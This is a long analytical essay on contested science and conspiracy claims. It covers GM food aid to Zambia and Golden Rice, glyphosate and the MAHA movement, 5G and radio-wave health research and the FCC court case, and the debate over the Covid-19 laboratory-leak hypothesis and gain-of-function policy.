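Supporters of GM crops say the campaign against them did serious harm in poor countries. In 2002, when more than two million Zambians needed food, President Levy Mwanawasa rejected American maize because some of it was GM, and called it poison. He refused it even as flour, which could not have spread GM plants to Zambian fields. Zambian officials also feared losing exports to Europe, and critics of the United States asked why it had not given money to buy grain in the region. Aid agencies eventually found other food. Some writers blame the refusal for deaths, but there is no reliable count.

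Golden Rice is genetically modified to produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. The World Health Organization estimates that vitamin A deficiency blinds hundreds of thousands of children a year and kills many of them. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve the rice for commercial growing, eight years after protesters tore up a field trial. In April 2024 a Philippine appeals court withdrew the permit at the request of Greenpeace and a farmers' group, citing a lack of scientific certainty about safety. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in 2014 that a decade's delay had led to the loss of 1.4 million years of healthy life in India alone.

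That estimate assumes the rice was ready and that people would have eaten it. The first version, announced around 2000, contained little beta-carotene, and some later varieties yielded poorly. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover argue that these problems held the rice back more than activists did. They also note that vitamin A deficiency among young Filipino children fell from about 40% in 2003 to 15% in 2008 without Golden Rice. Researchers also damaged their own cause by feeding the rice to Chinese children without telling the parents clearly that it was GM. A journal retracted that study in 2015. These are good objections to blaming activists for the delay before 2021, but they do not justify withdrawing a permit on safety grounds when several regulators had found the rice safe.

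Most of these opponents were not conspiracy theorists, but false claims circulated widely. Lynas, Adams and Conrow (2022), in *Misinformation in the media*, estimated that misinformation appeared in 9% of global news coverage of GMOs from 2019 to 2021 and in about a fifth of African coverage. They counted as misinformation anything that contradicted a widely accepted scientific consensus. Lynas and Conrow worked for the Alliance for Science, which promotes agricultural biotechnology.

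### The Make America Healthy Again movement against Roundup

In 2026 glyphosate divided the Trump administration from some of its supporters. Kennedy's Make America Healthy Again (MAHA) movement includes both people who believe false claims about vaccines and people with ordinary worries about pesticides. *Trump tried to appease MAHA's fury over Roundup. It backfired* (Horn-Muller, 2026) profiles one supporter, a Texas rancher who grows organic food and prefers to call herself "MAHA-aligned".

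In February Trump signed an order declaring American production of glyphosate "central to American economic and national security" (White House, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus*, 2026). Producers that follow federal directives under the order receive legal immunity, according to Farm Policy News' *Trump Signs Order Protecting Glyphosate, Phosphorus Production* (2026). Kennedy, who had sued Monsanto as a lawyer, said he disagreed.

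On 25 June the Supreme Court ruled for Monsanto by seven votes to two. Hjelmaas, in *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings*, explains that users cannot sue under state law over a missing cancer warning if the EPA approved the label without one. The court decided who controls the label, and did not rule on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Borst and King (2026), in *Supreme Court Roundup ruling re-ups MAHA midterms threats*, quote the MAHA campaigner Kelly Ryerson calling the outcome a "domestic chemical attack". She was describing a dispute about labels as a deliberate assault, but her complaint that the government had sided with a manufacturer was accurate, since the administration had backed Monsanto.

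Trump then began promoting farming methods that MAHA favours (Etzel, 2026, *Trump boosts MAHA-style farming after movement suffers Roundup loss*). The movement wanted the EPA to ban glyphosate until it finished its review. Lee Zeldin, the agency's head, said he did not want to prejudge his staff's work (McKinnon, 2026, *MAHA Pushes Glyphosate Ban as EPA Nears New Safety Review*). In September the EPA and Kennedy's department agreed to gather more evidence for the review, which was expected early in 2027 (Neeley, 2026, *EPA, HHS partner on glyphosate study*). MAHA's influence had so far led to more research, but not to a ban or the right to sue.

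Scientists at the National Institutes of Health, which Kennedy oversees, released some of that research in November, in three analyses. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Three New NIH Studies Link Glyphosate to Cancer* (2026) welcomed them as evidence against the EPA's position. Health Nerd (2026), in *Glyphosate Still Probably Doesn't Cause Cancer*, replied that they contained no new data and showed little sign of a link. Researchers still disagreed in early December, according to PBS News' *Does this weed killer cause cancer?* (2026). Health Nerd based his argument on the analyses themselves, but his subtitle called them "more bizarre pseudoscience coming out of the Trump administration". Kennedy's support helped fund research on a reasonable question, but it also gave sceptics a reason to distrust the results before reading them.

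## What did the 5G conspiracy theories do to research and regulation on radio waves?

Scientists were arguing about whether radio waves from mobile phones could harm health long before operators began launching 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, in 2019. In 2020 some people came to believe that 5G was causing Covid-19, and a few of them set fire to phone masts. That belief was absurd, but the older question about phones and health remained, and a group known for false claims about vaccines later won a court case over it.

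### Heating, and effects below the heating limits

X-rays are *ionising* radiation, which means they carry enough energy to knock electrons off atoms and damage DNA. Radio waves, which are *non-ionising*, carry their energy in much smaller packets. At 3.5 gigahertz (GHz), a typical 5G frequency, breaking a chemical bond in DNA takes a couple of hundred thousand times more energy than one packet has. A stronger signal delivers more packets, which warm tissue the way a microwave oven warms food.

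Regulators therefore set their limits to prevent harmful heating. Laboratory animals start to behave abnormally when they absorb radio energy at about 4 watts per kilogram (W/kg). The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limits public exposure to a fiftieth of that, 0.08 W/kg averaged over the whole body. Because a phone heats mainly the part of the body next to it, the FCC also has a separate limit of 1.6 W/kg for any gram of tissue.

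Some laboratories have reported DNA damage, reduced fertility or *oxidative stress* (a build-up of reactive molecules) from radio waves too weak to heat tissue much. Nobody has established how radio waves would cause these effects. That is a reason to demand strong evidence, but it does not prove the effects are impossible. According to *Does personal relevance moderate communication effects?*, a study of how people respond to information about 5G, heating is the only biological effect researchers have found consistently.

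5G uses one band of frequencies close to those of earlier networks and another at 26–28 GHz. Waves in the higher band penetrate only about a millimetre into the body. Researchers have studied them less than lower-frequency waves, so there is a reasonable case for more experiments.

### Tumours in rats

The most alarming evidence came from the National Toxicology Program (NTP), the federal body that later reviewed fluoride. It exposed rats to phone signals for about nine hours a day over two years, at 1.5, 3 or 6 W/kg. Its final report, *NTP Technical Report on the Toxicology and Carcinogenesis Studies* (2018), found "clear evidence" of cancer in male rats. With one type of signal, 6 of the 90 males on the highest dose developed a malignant schwannoma, a rare nerve tumour, in the heart, compared with none of the 90 unexposed males. If the radiation had no effect, all six tumours would fall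 in the same group about 3% of the time.

There were reasons to interpret the results cautiously. The NTP found no clear effect in female rats or in mice, and exposed male rats lived longer than unexposed ones. The highest dose was 75 times the public limit for whole-body exposure, although the lowest was close to the FCC's limit for any single gram of tissue.

In 2025 Meike Mevissen and colleagues reviewed 52 animal studies for the World Health Organization (WHO). They concluded with high certainty that radio waves increase heart schwannomas and gliomas, a type of brain tumour, in male rats. That judgement relied heavily on the NTP's experiment and one by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy.

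Japanese and Korean teams then repeated part of the NTP's experiment (ARPANSA, *Korean and Japanese studies agree that radiofrequency exposure does not cause cancer*, 2026). Both exposed male rats to radiofrequency radiation at 4 W/kg, and neither found that it caused cancer. In *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*, the Japanese team called its result "strong evidence" against a reproducible effect.

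Ron Melnick, who had led the design of the NTP's study, disagreed. He and two colleagues argued that using a single dose, with less statistical power, had "biased the study toward null results" (Microwave News' *Commentary on Japanese-Korean NTP Lite Project* (2026)). They have a point about the heart tumours. In the NTP's study, three males developed them at 3 W/kg and six at 6 W/kg, so we might expect about four at 4 W/kg. In groups of 90, a difference of four tumours to none would not be statistically significant. Still, two separate teams did not find the effect, and Mevissen's review appeared too early to include their results.

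### Phone users and brain cancer

The evidence on people is more reassuring. In 2011 the WHO's cancer agency classified radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic", partly because of an international study called Interphone. In that study, the heaviest phone users had 40% higher odds of glioma than people who did not use mobile phones regularly, but regular users as a whole had 19% lower odds. Few people think phones protect against brain tumours, so bias in the study probably produced the lower odds and may also have produced the higher odds. For example, patients with a tumour may overestimate how much they used their phones.

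A 2024 review for the WHO, led by Ken Karipidis of Australia's radiation protection agency, covered 63 papers and found no association between mobile phones and brain tumours, even among people who had used them longest. In *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields*, Pappas cites a study of more than 250,000 people that also found no increase in brain cancer. Brain cancer incidence in Australia has not risen either, despite 20 years of rapid growth in wireless technology.

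Microwave News' *Old Wine in New Bottles* (2024) objected that many of Karipidis's co-authors had close ties to the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), whose exposure guidelines many countries use. The objection is fair, because they were assessing evidence that could discredit their colleagues' guidelines. But those ties cannot explain why national cancer registries show no rise.

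James Lin, a former member of ICNIRP, attacked the WHO's reviews more broadly in *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure to RF/microwave radiation* (2025). He complained that the review of oxidative stress had excluded about 99.5% of the relevant research. By contrast, 89% of the 367 papers on a list kept by the researcher Henry Lai reported significant effects. A commentary on Lin's article, *Health and safety practices and policies concerning human exposure* (2026), replied that the reviewers had found most of the studies too poor to support confident conclusions, and had not dismissed effects below the heating limits.

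Counting positive papers is a bad way to settle this, since hundreds of small studies can share the same flaws. Kenneth Foster, a bioengineer, told Pappas that many of them are exploratory and prone to bias. But studies too weak to show an effect can't rule one out either. The legitimate part of the concern therefore justifies better experiments, but it gives people little reason to fear their phones.

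### From Russian television to Covid-19

Stories about 5G were spreading by 2018. When hundreds of starlings died in a park in The Hague that autumn, websites blamed a 5G test, though the test had taken place months earlier. William Broad of *The New York Times* reported in May 2019 that Russia's RT America channel had already run seven programmes that year on 5G's supposed dangers. One of its reporters told viewers that the technology "might kill you". Broad suggested that Russia wanted to slow down its rivals while it built its own network. His newspaper had recently announced a 5G partnership with the mobile operator Verizon, which sceptics could cite against its reporting.

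RT did not invent the concern. That spring Brussels had halted a 5G trial because the network could not meet the region's strict radiation limits, and the environment minister said residents were not guinea pigs. As with GM food, the number of programmes does not measure how many viewers believed them.

The claimed link between 5G and the pandemic appeared in January 2020, when the Belgian newspaper *Het Laatste Nieuws* interviewed a family doctor who thought 5G was dangerous. The article noted that Wuhan had recently acquired 5G masts and raised a possible connection with the new virus. The newspaper withdrew the article within hours, but campaigners had already begun sharing the idea. In one version, 5G weakened people's immune systems, and in another, the virus was a cover story for radiation sickness. Neither could explain why Covid-19 was spreading in Iran, which had almost no 5G network.

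By April about half the people surveyed by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, had come across claims linking 5G to the virus. People who rejected the claims also helped to spread them. Wasim Ahmed and colleagues examined 233 tweets sampled from a network discussing 5G and the coronavirus, and found that 35% endorsed the idea of a link and 32% denounced it.

### Burning masts and harassing engineers

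*The New York Times* reported that by 10 April 2020, people in Britain had carried out more than 30 acts of arson and vandalism against masts and other equipment that month, and had harassed engineers in about 80 other incidents. By early May the operators' trade body, Mobile UK, had counted attacks on 77 masts. Many did not carry 5G. One served a temporary hospital for Covid-19 patients in Birmingham.

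The psychologists Daniel Jolley and Jenny Paterson surveyed 601 people in Britain for *Pylons Ablaze* (2020). People who believed more strongly that 5G was connected with Covid-19 tended to be angrier, and angrier people were more inclined to say that the attacks were justified and that they might do something similar. These associations were strongest among people who scored high on paranoia.

Jolley and Paterson preregistered the survey, but they measured everything at once, so they could not show that belief caused the anger. People who are already angry may be more drawn to a theory that gives them someone to blame. Respondents who said they might attack a mast would not necessarily do it, and the survey could not identify which believers would.

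The attacks do not seem to have slowed the spread of 5G in Britain much, but they made it easy to mention anyone worried about radio waves alongside arsonists. For example, HealthDay's *No link between cellphone use, brain cancer, major report finds* (2024), an article about the WHO's cancer review, brought up the attacks.

### What the FCC failed to explain

American residents who object to a mast on health grounds have little legal recourse. A 1996 federal law bars state and local governments from refusing a mast because of "the environmental effects of radio frequency emissions" if the mast meets the FCC's limits. Knox Planning's legal guide *Wireless Towers* states that only the FCC can make such decisions. A council can still object to a mast's appearance, which gives people who fear radiation a reason to argue about appearance instead.

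The FCC's limits on exposure to radio waves have great legal importance, and the agency last updated them in 1996. In 2013 it asked whether they were still adequate, and in 2019 it decided to keep them. Several campaign groups sued, including Environmental Health Trust and Children's Health Defense, and the D.C. Circuit combined their petitions. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who then led Children's Health Defense, was one of the lawyers named on their brief. In August 2021 the court ruled largely in the campaigners' favour, by two votes to one (*Environmental Health Trust v. Federal Communications Commission*, 2021).

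The court faulted the FCC for failing to explain why its limits protected people from harms other than cancer. The campaigners had submitted studies that reported effects on memory and sperm, among other things. In response, the FCC relied mainly on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had said that the weight of the evidence showed no health problems but had not explained why it rejected those studies. Judge Robert Wilkins wrote that accepting this response would make the court's review "nothing more than a rubber stamp".

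The same flaw undermined the FCC's other conclusions. It had not properly addressed children, long-term exposure or newer technologies, and it had dismissed complaints that its tests allow a phone to be placed up to 2.5 centimetres from a dummy's body. It had also ignored a letter from the Department of the Interior about migratory birds.

The campaigners lost on cancer. The judges accepted the FCC's reasons for setting aside the NTP's rat study, including that the rats had received higher doses than people do. They also rejected the argument that the FCC had to do a new environmental review. They took "no position in the scientific debate" and left the limits in force, so the FCC could keep them if it gave proper reasons.

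Judge Karen Henderson objected in her dissent that the majority had relied on a handful of tentative papers. One listed 31 human studies that found no significant effect on behaviour and 20 that did, and at least four of the 20 found improvements. Her points about the science are good, but the FCC should have given that sort of explanation itself in 2019.

Children's Health Defense spread false claims about vaccines, but it was right to say that the FCC had not answered the evidence. It won its court case despite its reputation because the judges had to consider its argument, which mainstream bodies partly shared. The American Academy of Pediatrics, for example, had also asked for exposure limits that took account of children and pregnant women.

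### Kennedy's health department

Kennedy now runs the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA. In 2025, a strategy report by the administration's MAHA Commission called for a study of electromagnetic radiation (DiMella, *Cellphone health risks are focus of new government study*, 2026). In January 2026, the FDA took down webpages that said mobile phones were not dangerous. One had stated that "the weight of scientific evidence" did not link phone use to any health problems (Advisory Board, *Health policy roundup*, 2026).

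That was almost the same sentence the judges had found inadequate in 2021. The FDA could have published its reasons for believing it. Instead, a spokesman said only that the pages contained "old conclusions", according to KFF Health News' *HHS Studying Cellphone Effects On Health* (2026). The department cited no new evidence that phones were harmful, and the Japanese and Korean results published that month suggested they were not.

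In April the National Institutes of Health invited researchers to propose work on low-intensity radiation, though NIH's *Characterizing Interactions between Biology and Electromagnetic Radiation* (2026) did not itself offer funding. On 17 September HHS (2026) asked experts and the public for evidence on health effects. Pappas reports that HHS also asked for stories from people who believed phones, Wi-Fi or other devices had harmed them.

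Such stories cannot show what caused the symptoms. In 2010 James Rubin and colleagues reviewed 46 experiments on people who said that electromagnetic fields made them ill. Neither the volunteers nor the experimenters knew when the fields were on. They found no good evidence that the fields caused the symptoms, and volunteers often felt ill during sham exposures too.

Kennedy announced the request for evidence at a Children's Health Defense conference, where he also promised to investigate "chemtrails", the supposed secret spraying of chemicals from aircraft. He was grouping a question scientists have studied for decades with a claim that has no evidence behind it. So far his interest has not led to stricter limits. In January the analyst Blair Levin thought new rules were unlikely, and the FCC was considering ways to make it easier to build wireless networks (Broadband Breakfast's *RFK Jr.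 ‘Very Concerned’ About Cellphone Radiation, Launches Safety Study* (2026)).

### Do researchers avoid the subject?

There is very little evidence that the 5G theories have driven scientists out of the field. One scientist told a Swiss news site that researchers like her constantly met the attitude that there "cannot be any health risks", and that people had tried to tell them how to do their work (Microwave News (2026)). She was describing pressure to find that radio waves are safe, and one interview cannot show whether conspiracy theorists made that pressure worse.

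The amount of research suggests that any stigma is limited. Foster estimates that scientists publish about a hundred studies a year on these exposures. The WHO commissioned 12 reviews, and two governments' researchers repeated part of an experiment that had cost more than $30 million. The NTP said in 2024 that it planned no further studies of radio waves, but it cited technical difficulty and expense. Some scientists may still have chosen other subjects after 2020. Finding out would require surveying them or comparing grant applications from before and after the mast attacks.

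Pressure from industry began much earlier and is better documented. In the mid-1990s Henry Lai and Narendra Singh of the University of Washington found DNA breaks in the brain cells of rats exposed to microwaves. In a 1994 internal memo, written before Lai and Singh published the results, the phone manufacturer Motorola discussed how to respond and said it had "war-gamed" the issue.

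## How was the laboratory-leak hypothesis dismissed as a conspiracy theory, and what did that cost?

The Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV) had one of the world's largest collections of bat coronaviruses, and Covid-19 first appeared in the same city at the end of 2019. That was a good reason to ask whether the virus had escaped from a laboratory. The SARS virus had escaped from a laboratory in Beijing in 2004, when workers caught it and passed it on to others, one of whom died.

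For more than a year, many scientists, journalists and fact-checkers treated the idea that the virus leaked from a laboratory in Wuhan as a conspiracy theory. The American government now presents a leak as established fact, but the evidence does not support that certainty either.

### Four versions of the hypothesis

People have used "lab leak" to mean at least four things. In the simplest version, a researcher caught a natural bat virus and passed it on. Casadevall, Weiss and Imperiale (2021) defined a laboratory accident this way in *mBio*. In the second version, scientists altered a virus for research and it escaped. In the third, the escaped virus was a weapon under development, and in the fourth, someone released the virus on purpose.

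A laboratory accident is not a conspiracy, although hiding one would be. The versions of the hypothesis need different evidence. Engineering might leave signs in the virus's genome, but a natural virus that infected a researcher could look just like one that came from a market animal. Investigators would need laboratory records, stored samples or staff blood tests to tell them apart. A 2023 review, *A Critical Analysis of the Evidence for the SARS-CoV-2 Origin Hypotheses*, argues that researchers who only stored a sample would be very unlikely to catch anything from it, so an escaped virus should show signs of having grown in a laboratory. That argument counts against an infection inside the WIV, but not against a researcher being infected in a bat cave.

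Researchers who studied public opinion often ignored these differences. Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland (2020), in *Framing the Origins of COVID-19*, tested messages about an animal origin and about a human-engineered virus, but not about the simplest kind of accident, the escape of a natural virus from a laboratory. *Is It All a Conspiracy?*, a 2021 survey in China, listed the idea that the virus came from a Wuhan research institute alongside the idea that 5G helped spread it.

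### Early 2020

Stories that the virus was a bioweapon began in January 2020, and scientists had reason to expect them. Science-Based Medicine, a blog that criticises pseudoscience, points out that similar stories had followed HIV, Ebola and swine flu, and that Russian propagandists had spread the one about HIV.

On 19 February, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Strictly, a bat virus that escaped from a laboratory freezer would still have a natural origin, but few readers would have noticed the distinction. The Chinese state broadcaster reported the statement under the headline *Coronavirus 'bioweapon theory' is bogus, say 27 experts in Lancet* (CGTN, 2020).

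The signatories declared no competing interests. Emails that campaigners obtained later that year showed that Peter Daszak had drafted the statement. He ran EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit that had passed American research money to the WIV. *The Lancet* published a fuller disclosure in June 2021.

Meanwhile Tom Cotton, a Republican senator from Arkansas, had been asking about the laboratory. On 16 February he told Fox News that there was no evidence the disease had started there but that the question deserved an answer. On Twitter he listed four possibilities and called one of them, a deliberate release, very unlikely. His list mostly matched the four versions above, but it included a natural origin instead of a research accident involving an altered virus. *Medical journal Lancet disavows coronavirus conspiracy theories*, a hostile article from the left-wing watchdog Media Matters, quotes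 him as saying that natural causes were "still the most likely hypothesis".

*The Washington Post* nevertheless said in a headline that Cotton was repeating a conspiracy theory "that was already debunked". Its article quoted Richard Ebright, a biologist at Rutgers University, rejecting the idea of a bioweapon. That did not answer Cotton's question about an accident, which Ebright considered possible. A 2020 journal article, *Impacts of Rumors and Conspiracy Theories Surrounding COVID-19 on Preparedness Programs*, likewise reported only that Cotton suspected a weapons laboratory. In 2021 the *Post* removed the words "debunked" and "conspiracy theory", explaining that nobody had determined the virus's origin when the article ran or since.

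The most influential paper, "The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2", appeared in *Nature Medicine* on 17 March. In it, Kristian Andersen of Scripps Research and four colleagues argued that nobody had engineered the virus. It attached well to human cells, but in a way that existing models would not have led a designer to choose, and it was not built on any virus that laboratories were known to use for such work. Andersen and his colleagues admitted that nobody could yet prove or disprove the other explanations. But they wrote that they did not believe "any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible", and their genetic arguments could not support a conclusion that broad.

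Readers had opened the paper about three million times within weeks, according to the *Visual timeline* by U.S. Right to Know, a group that campaigns for disclosure. Andersen was even more definite in public, saying that the genome data could "firmly determine" a natural origin (Lab Manager's *COVID-19 Epidemic Has a Natural Origin, Scientists Say*).

Critics could still publish. *The genetic structure of SARS‐CoV‐2 does not rule out a laboratory origin*, which appeared in a journal in November 2020, argued that researchers could have foreseen how well the virus would bind to human cells.

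### What the authors wrote in private

At the end of January 2020 Andersen had told Anthony Fauci, who headed the federal institute that funds research on infectious diseases, that some features of the virus looked as if someone might have engineered them. A few days later he wrote to his co-authors that a laboratory escape was "so friggin' likely" because the WIV was already doing that type of work. Another author, Andrew Rambaut, worried about the uproar if anyone serious accused China of even an accidental release. He suggested that, since they could not tell an escape from natural evolution, they should be content to attribute the virus to natural processes. Andersen agreed, though he said he hated bringing politics into science. The email to Fauci became public in 2021, and a congressional investigation made most of the other messages public in 2023.

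Critics concluded that the authors had misled the public for political reasons. Biosafety Now, a group that Ebright helped found, asked the journal to retract the paper, which it said had played the central role in spreading a "false narrative" (Biosafety Now's *"Proximal Origins" Retraction Request #1*).

The authors say they changed their minds as evidence came in. In February 2020, for example, they learned of a pangolin coronavirus whose attachment site closely resembled the one that had worried them. In *How covid conspiracies jeopardise pandemic prevention efforts* (Holmes and colleagues), four of the five deny that officials pressed them to favour a natural origin or rewarded them with grants, and say they were quoted selectively. They also say that a laboratory origin is not in itself a conspiracy theory and that they still take the possibility seriously.

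There is nothing wrong with changing one's mind in six weeks, and the pangolin virus was a good reason to doubt engineering. But it had no bearing on whether a researcher had caught a natural virus. In mid-April, after publication, Andersen told his colleagues that he was still not fully convinced that nobody had grown the virus in a laboratory, and that they could not fully rule out engineering. The messages show that the authors were less certain than their paper suggested, and that at least two of them had discussed the political consequences of what they would say. They do not show that the authors believed in a leak and lied about it.

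### Facebook's ban and the *Science* letter

In April 2020 President Trump said he had seen evidence that gave him a high degree of confidence in a laboratory origin, but he did not produce it. Alina Chan, a molecular biologist, later said that scientists had avoided calling for an investigation because they feared being associated with Trump and helping racists. Her account is the clearest evidence of an association effect in this case, although she is one scientist and strongly committed to the laboratory hypothesis.

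Facebook's fact-checkers marked a *New York Post* column about a possible leak as false in February 2020. On 8 February 2021, the company began removing posts that claimed the virus was man-made, though the rule did not mention the escape of a natural virus. Facebook dropped the rule on 26 May, citing continuing investigations, the same day President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to re-examine the virus's origin. In internal messages from that July, which Congress later released, an employee blamed the removals partly on pressure from the administration and said the company should not have made them.

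By then, scientists had made the question respectable again. In March 2021 a joint team from the WHO and China had called a laboratory accident "extremely unlikely". On 14 May, 18 scientists complained in a letter to *Science* that the team had devoted only 4 of its report's 313 pages to that possibility. They wrote that an accident and a natural origin both "remain viable". They had no decisive new evidence, and the case for keeping the question open had been almost as strong a year earlier.

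### Where the evidence stands

Michael Worobey, one of the letter's signatories, later led some of the strongest research in favour of a natural origin. The earliest known patients lived in a cluster around the Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. In 2022 he and others, including four of the five people who wrote the *Nature Medicine* paper, showed that surface samples that tested positive for the virus were concentrated in the part of the market where traders sold wildlife. In 2024 another study found that the same samples contained genetic material from raccoon dogs and civets, which can both catch such viruses. Holmes and colleagues concede that this does not prove infected animals were the source.

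Sceptics reply that doctors looked for early cases partly among people connected with the market, which could have created the cluster. Worobey's team answered that patients with no known link to the market lived even closer to it than those with a link. Nobody found an infected animal, because the authorities cleared the market before anyone tested the live mammals on sale.

Either explanation involves a coincidence. If the virus came from the WIV, it first spread widely around one of the few places in Wuhan that sold live wild mammals. If it came from the market, it emerged in a city with a leading bat coronavirus laboratory, more than a thousand kilometres from the bats that carry its closest known relatives. A 2018 funding proposal strengthens suspicion of the laboratory. In it, EcoHealth Alliance, the WIV and others asked an American defence agency to fund work that included adding to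 bat coronaviruses a feature that SARS-CoV-2 has and its close relatives lack. The agency refused, and there is no evidence that anyone did the work. No one has shown that the WIV had SARS-CoV-2 or an immediate ancestor of it before the pandemic.

The WHO's advisory group of 27 experts, SAGO, reported in June 2025 that the weight of the evidence suggested a jump from animals to people (WHO (2025)). The group could not rule out a laboratory accident, according to CIDRAP's *WHO adds XFG to SARS-CoV-2 variants under monitoring*. China had not supplied hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals on sale or information about safety at Wuhan's laboratories. One critic told IPS (2025) that the report added "almost nothing" to what a few independent investigators had found. In February 2026, 23 of the original members repeated their conclusion in *Nature* and said nobody could be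 certain without more data (*COVID's origins*).

American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of the virus. The FBI favours a laboratory origin with moderate confidence, and the Department of Energy with low confidence. In January 2025 the CIA, which had been undecided for years, joined them after its outgoing director asked for a clear answer (KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab*). It too had low confidence, which according to Fortune (2025) means that the evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory". In the last full count, in June 2023, four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favoured a natural origin, also with low confidence. All the agencies agreed that the virus was not a weapon, and almost all thought it had not been genetically engineered. German newspapers reported in 2025 that Germany's foreign intelligence service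 had privately put the probability of a laboratory origin at 80–95% in 2020.

Scientists, however, lean towards a natural origin. In a survey published in 2024 by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, 168 virologists, epidemiologists and other experts on average gave a natural origin a 77% chance and a research accident 21%. A natural origin looks more likely on the published evidence, but a one-in-five chance that an accident killed millions of people is well worth investigating.

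### The accusations against Fauci

Since Trump returned to office, his administration has treated the question as settled. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) is subtitled "The True Origins of Covid-19". On 18 June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, released 67 documents under the headline *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID* (ODNI). She accused Fauci of manipulating intelligence assessments and lying to Congress.

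In *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*, DiResta (2026) compared the accusations with the documents. It was already known that American money had supported coronavirus research involving the WIV, but no document linked that research to the pandemic virus. Fauci had suggested scientists for the agencies to consult. Officials questioned whether to take his suggestions, and they rejected him as a reviewer because he would appear to have a conflict of interest. When congressmen complained that the agencies had ignored experts who favoured a leak, an official noted that the agencies had consulted every expert the congressmen named.

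The release did include one relevant document, a May 2020 assessment in which analysts at Lawrence Livermore, a federal laboratory, argued that the WIV had the skills and research programme needed to produce such a virus, according to U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe*. This shows that a leak was possible but falls far short of showing that one happened. The release also included a press statement from Children's Health Defense, Kennedy's former group. People with authority had dismissed a reasonable question as a conspiracy theory in 2020, and six years later the head of American intelligence was adding unsupported accusations to it.

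### What did the dismissal cost?

The share of Americans with at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists fell from 87% in April 2020 to 73% in October 2023, then recovered slightly, according to the Pew Research Center. Most of the decline was among Republicans. No one has measured how much of it was due to the dispute over the virus's origin, and people were also arguing about masks, school closures and vaccine mandates. The dismissal did not persuade most Americans. In a Quinnipiac poll in March 2023, 64% thought a laboratory leak was the more likely explanation.

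Perini and van Schie (2024), in *Rethinking the "Conspiracy Crisis"*, argue that the *Nature Medicine* paper and the conspiracy label impeded investigation of a leak, but they do not identify any evidence that was lost as a result. The most valuable evidence was in China, and some of it was gone before the label could have had any effect, because officials closed the market on 1 January 2020, seven weeks before the *Lancet* statement. China refused a second WHO study in July 2021, after Western scientists had begun to take the hypothesis seriously, so greater interest abroad would probably not have opened the WIV's records.

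The argument is stronger for evidence held in the United States. The 2018 grant proposal became public only through a leak in September 2021. EcoHealth Alliance and the defence agency both had copies, so Congress or reporters could have demanded it a year earlier if more of them had thought the question respectable. The proposal would not have settled the matter, but scientists could have considered it while forming their opinions.

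### Did the hypothesis itself do harm?

Many virologists think that promoting the hypothesis did more damage than dismissing it. James Alwine and 40 colleagues argued this in the *Journal of Virology* in 2024. They wrote that scientists had been threatened, that researchers had postponed or abandoned work on future pandemics, and that younger researchers were afraid to enter the field. They accepted that nobody could disprove a leak, but objected that journalists gave it constant attention without mentioning the stronger evidence for a natural origin.

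Alwine and his colleagues cite figures that show widespread harassment but do not connect it specifically with the laboratory hypothesis, and they give no count of abandoned projects. In a *Science* survey of researchers who had published on Covid-19, 38% of the 510 respondents said they had suffered insults, threats or other abuse, according to Science-Based Medicine. The survey went to more than 9,000 people, and those who had suffered abuse may have been more likely to reply. Scientists also received abuse over vaccines, masks and unproven drugs.

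Holmes and colleagues go further and say that conspiracy theories about the origin have helped to justify deep cuts to American medical research and foreign aid, and withdrawal from the WHO. Trump's withdrawal order did cite the WHO's handling of the pandemic, which gives the claim some support. But his administration had other reasons for cutting aid and research, and might well have done so anyway. Holmes and colleagues also worry that attention to laboratories distracts governments from the wildlife trade, but governments can regulate both, and neither risk depends on how this pandemic began.

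Some of the harassment came from people who accused named virologists of creating the virus or taking bribes, which goes well beyond asking whether an accident had happened. But the distinction gives limited comfort to researchers at the WIV, because even the most careful version of the hypothesis casts suspicion on a small group of identifiable people.

### Gain-of-function research

Scientists were worried about risky experiments long before Covid-19. *Gain-of-function* research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily, usually to learn how it might evolve. In 2011 researchers announced that they had made a bird flu virus that could pass between mammals. Yandell writes in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that others in the field stopped similar work for about a year and that new federal rules followed. Administrations of both parties then took up the issue. The Obama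 administration suspended funding for some experiments in 2014, and the first Trump administration replaced that suspension with case-by-case review in 2017, after what the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes as six years of debate.

The government's biosecurity advisers began discussing further reforms in January 2020 but put them aside to work on the pandemic, Zimmer and Mueller (2023) reported in *The New York Times*. Whatever its origin, Covid-19 strengthened the argument for extending the rules to viruses that spread widely but kill a small proportion of the people they infect. In May 2024 the Biden administration issued a broader policy. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had campaigned for tighter rules since the bird flu experiments, gave it an A minus (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024).

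On 5 May 2025, the day before that policy was due to take effect, Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function research and called for a replacement policy within 120 days. Lipsitch cautiously supported the order, but others thought its wording could stop useful, low-risk studies, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) and other agencies suspended 40 projects in 2025. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026).

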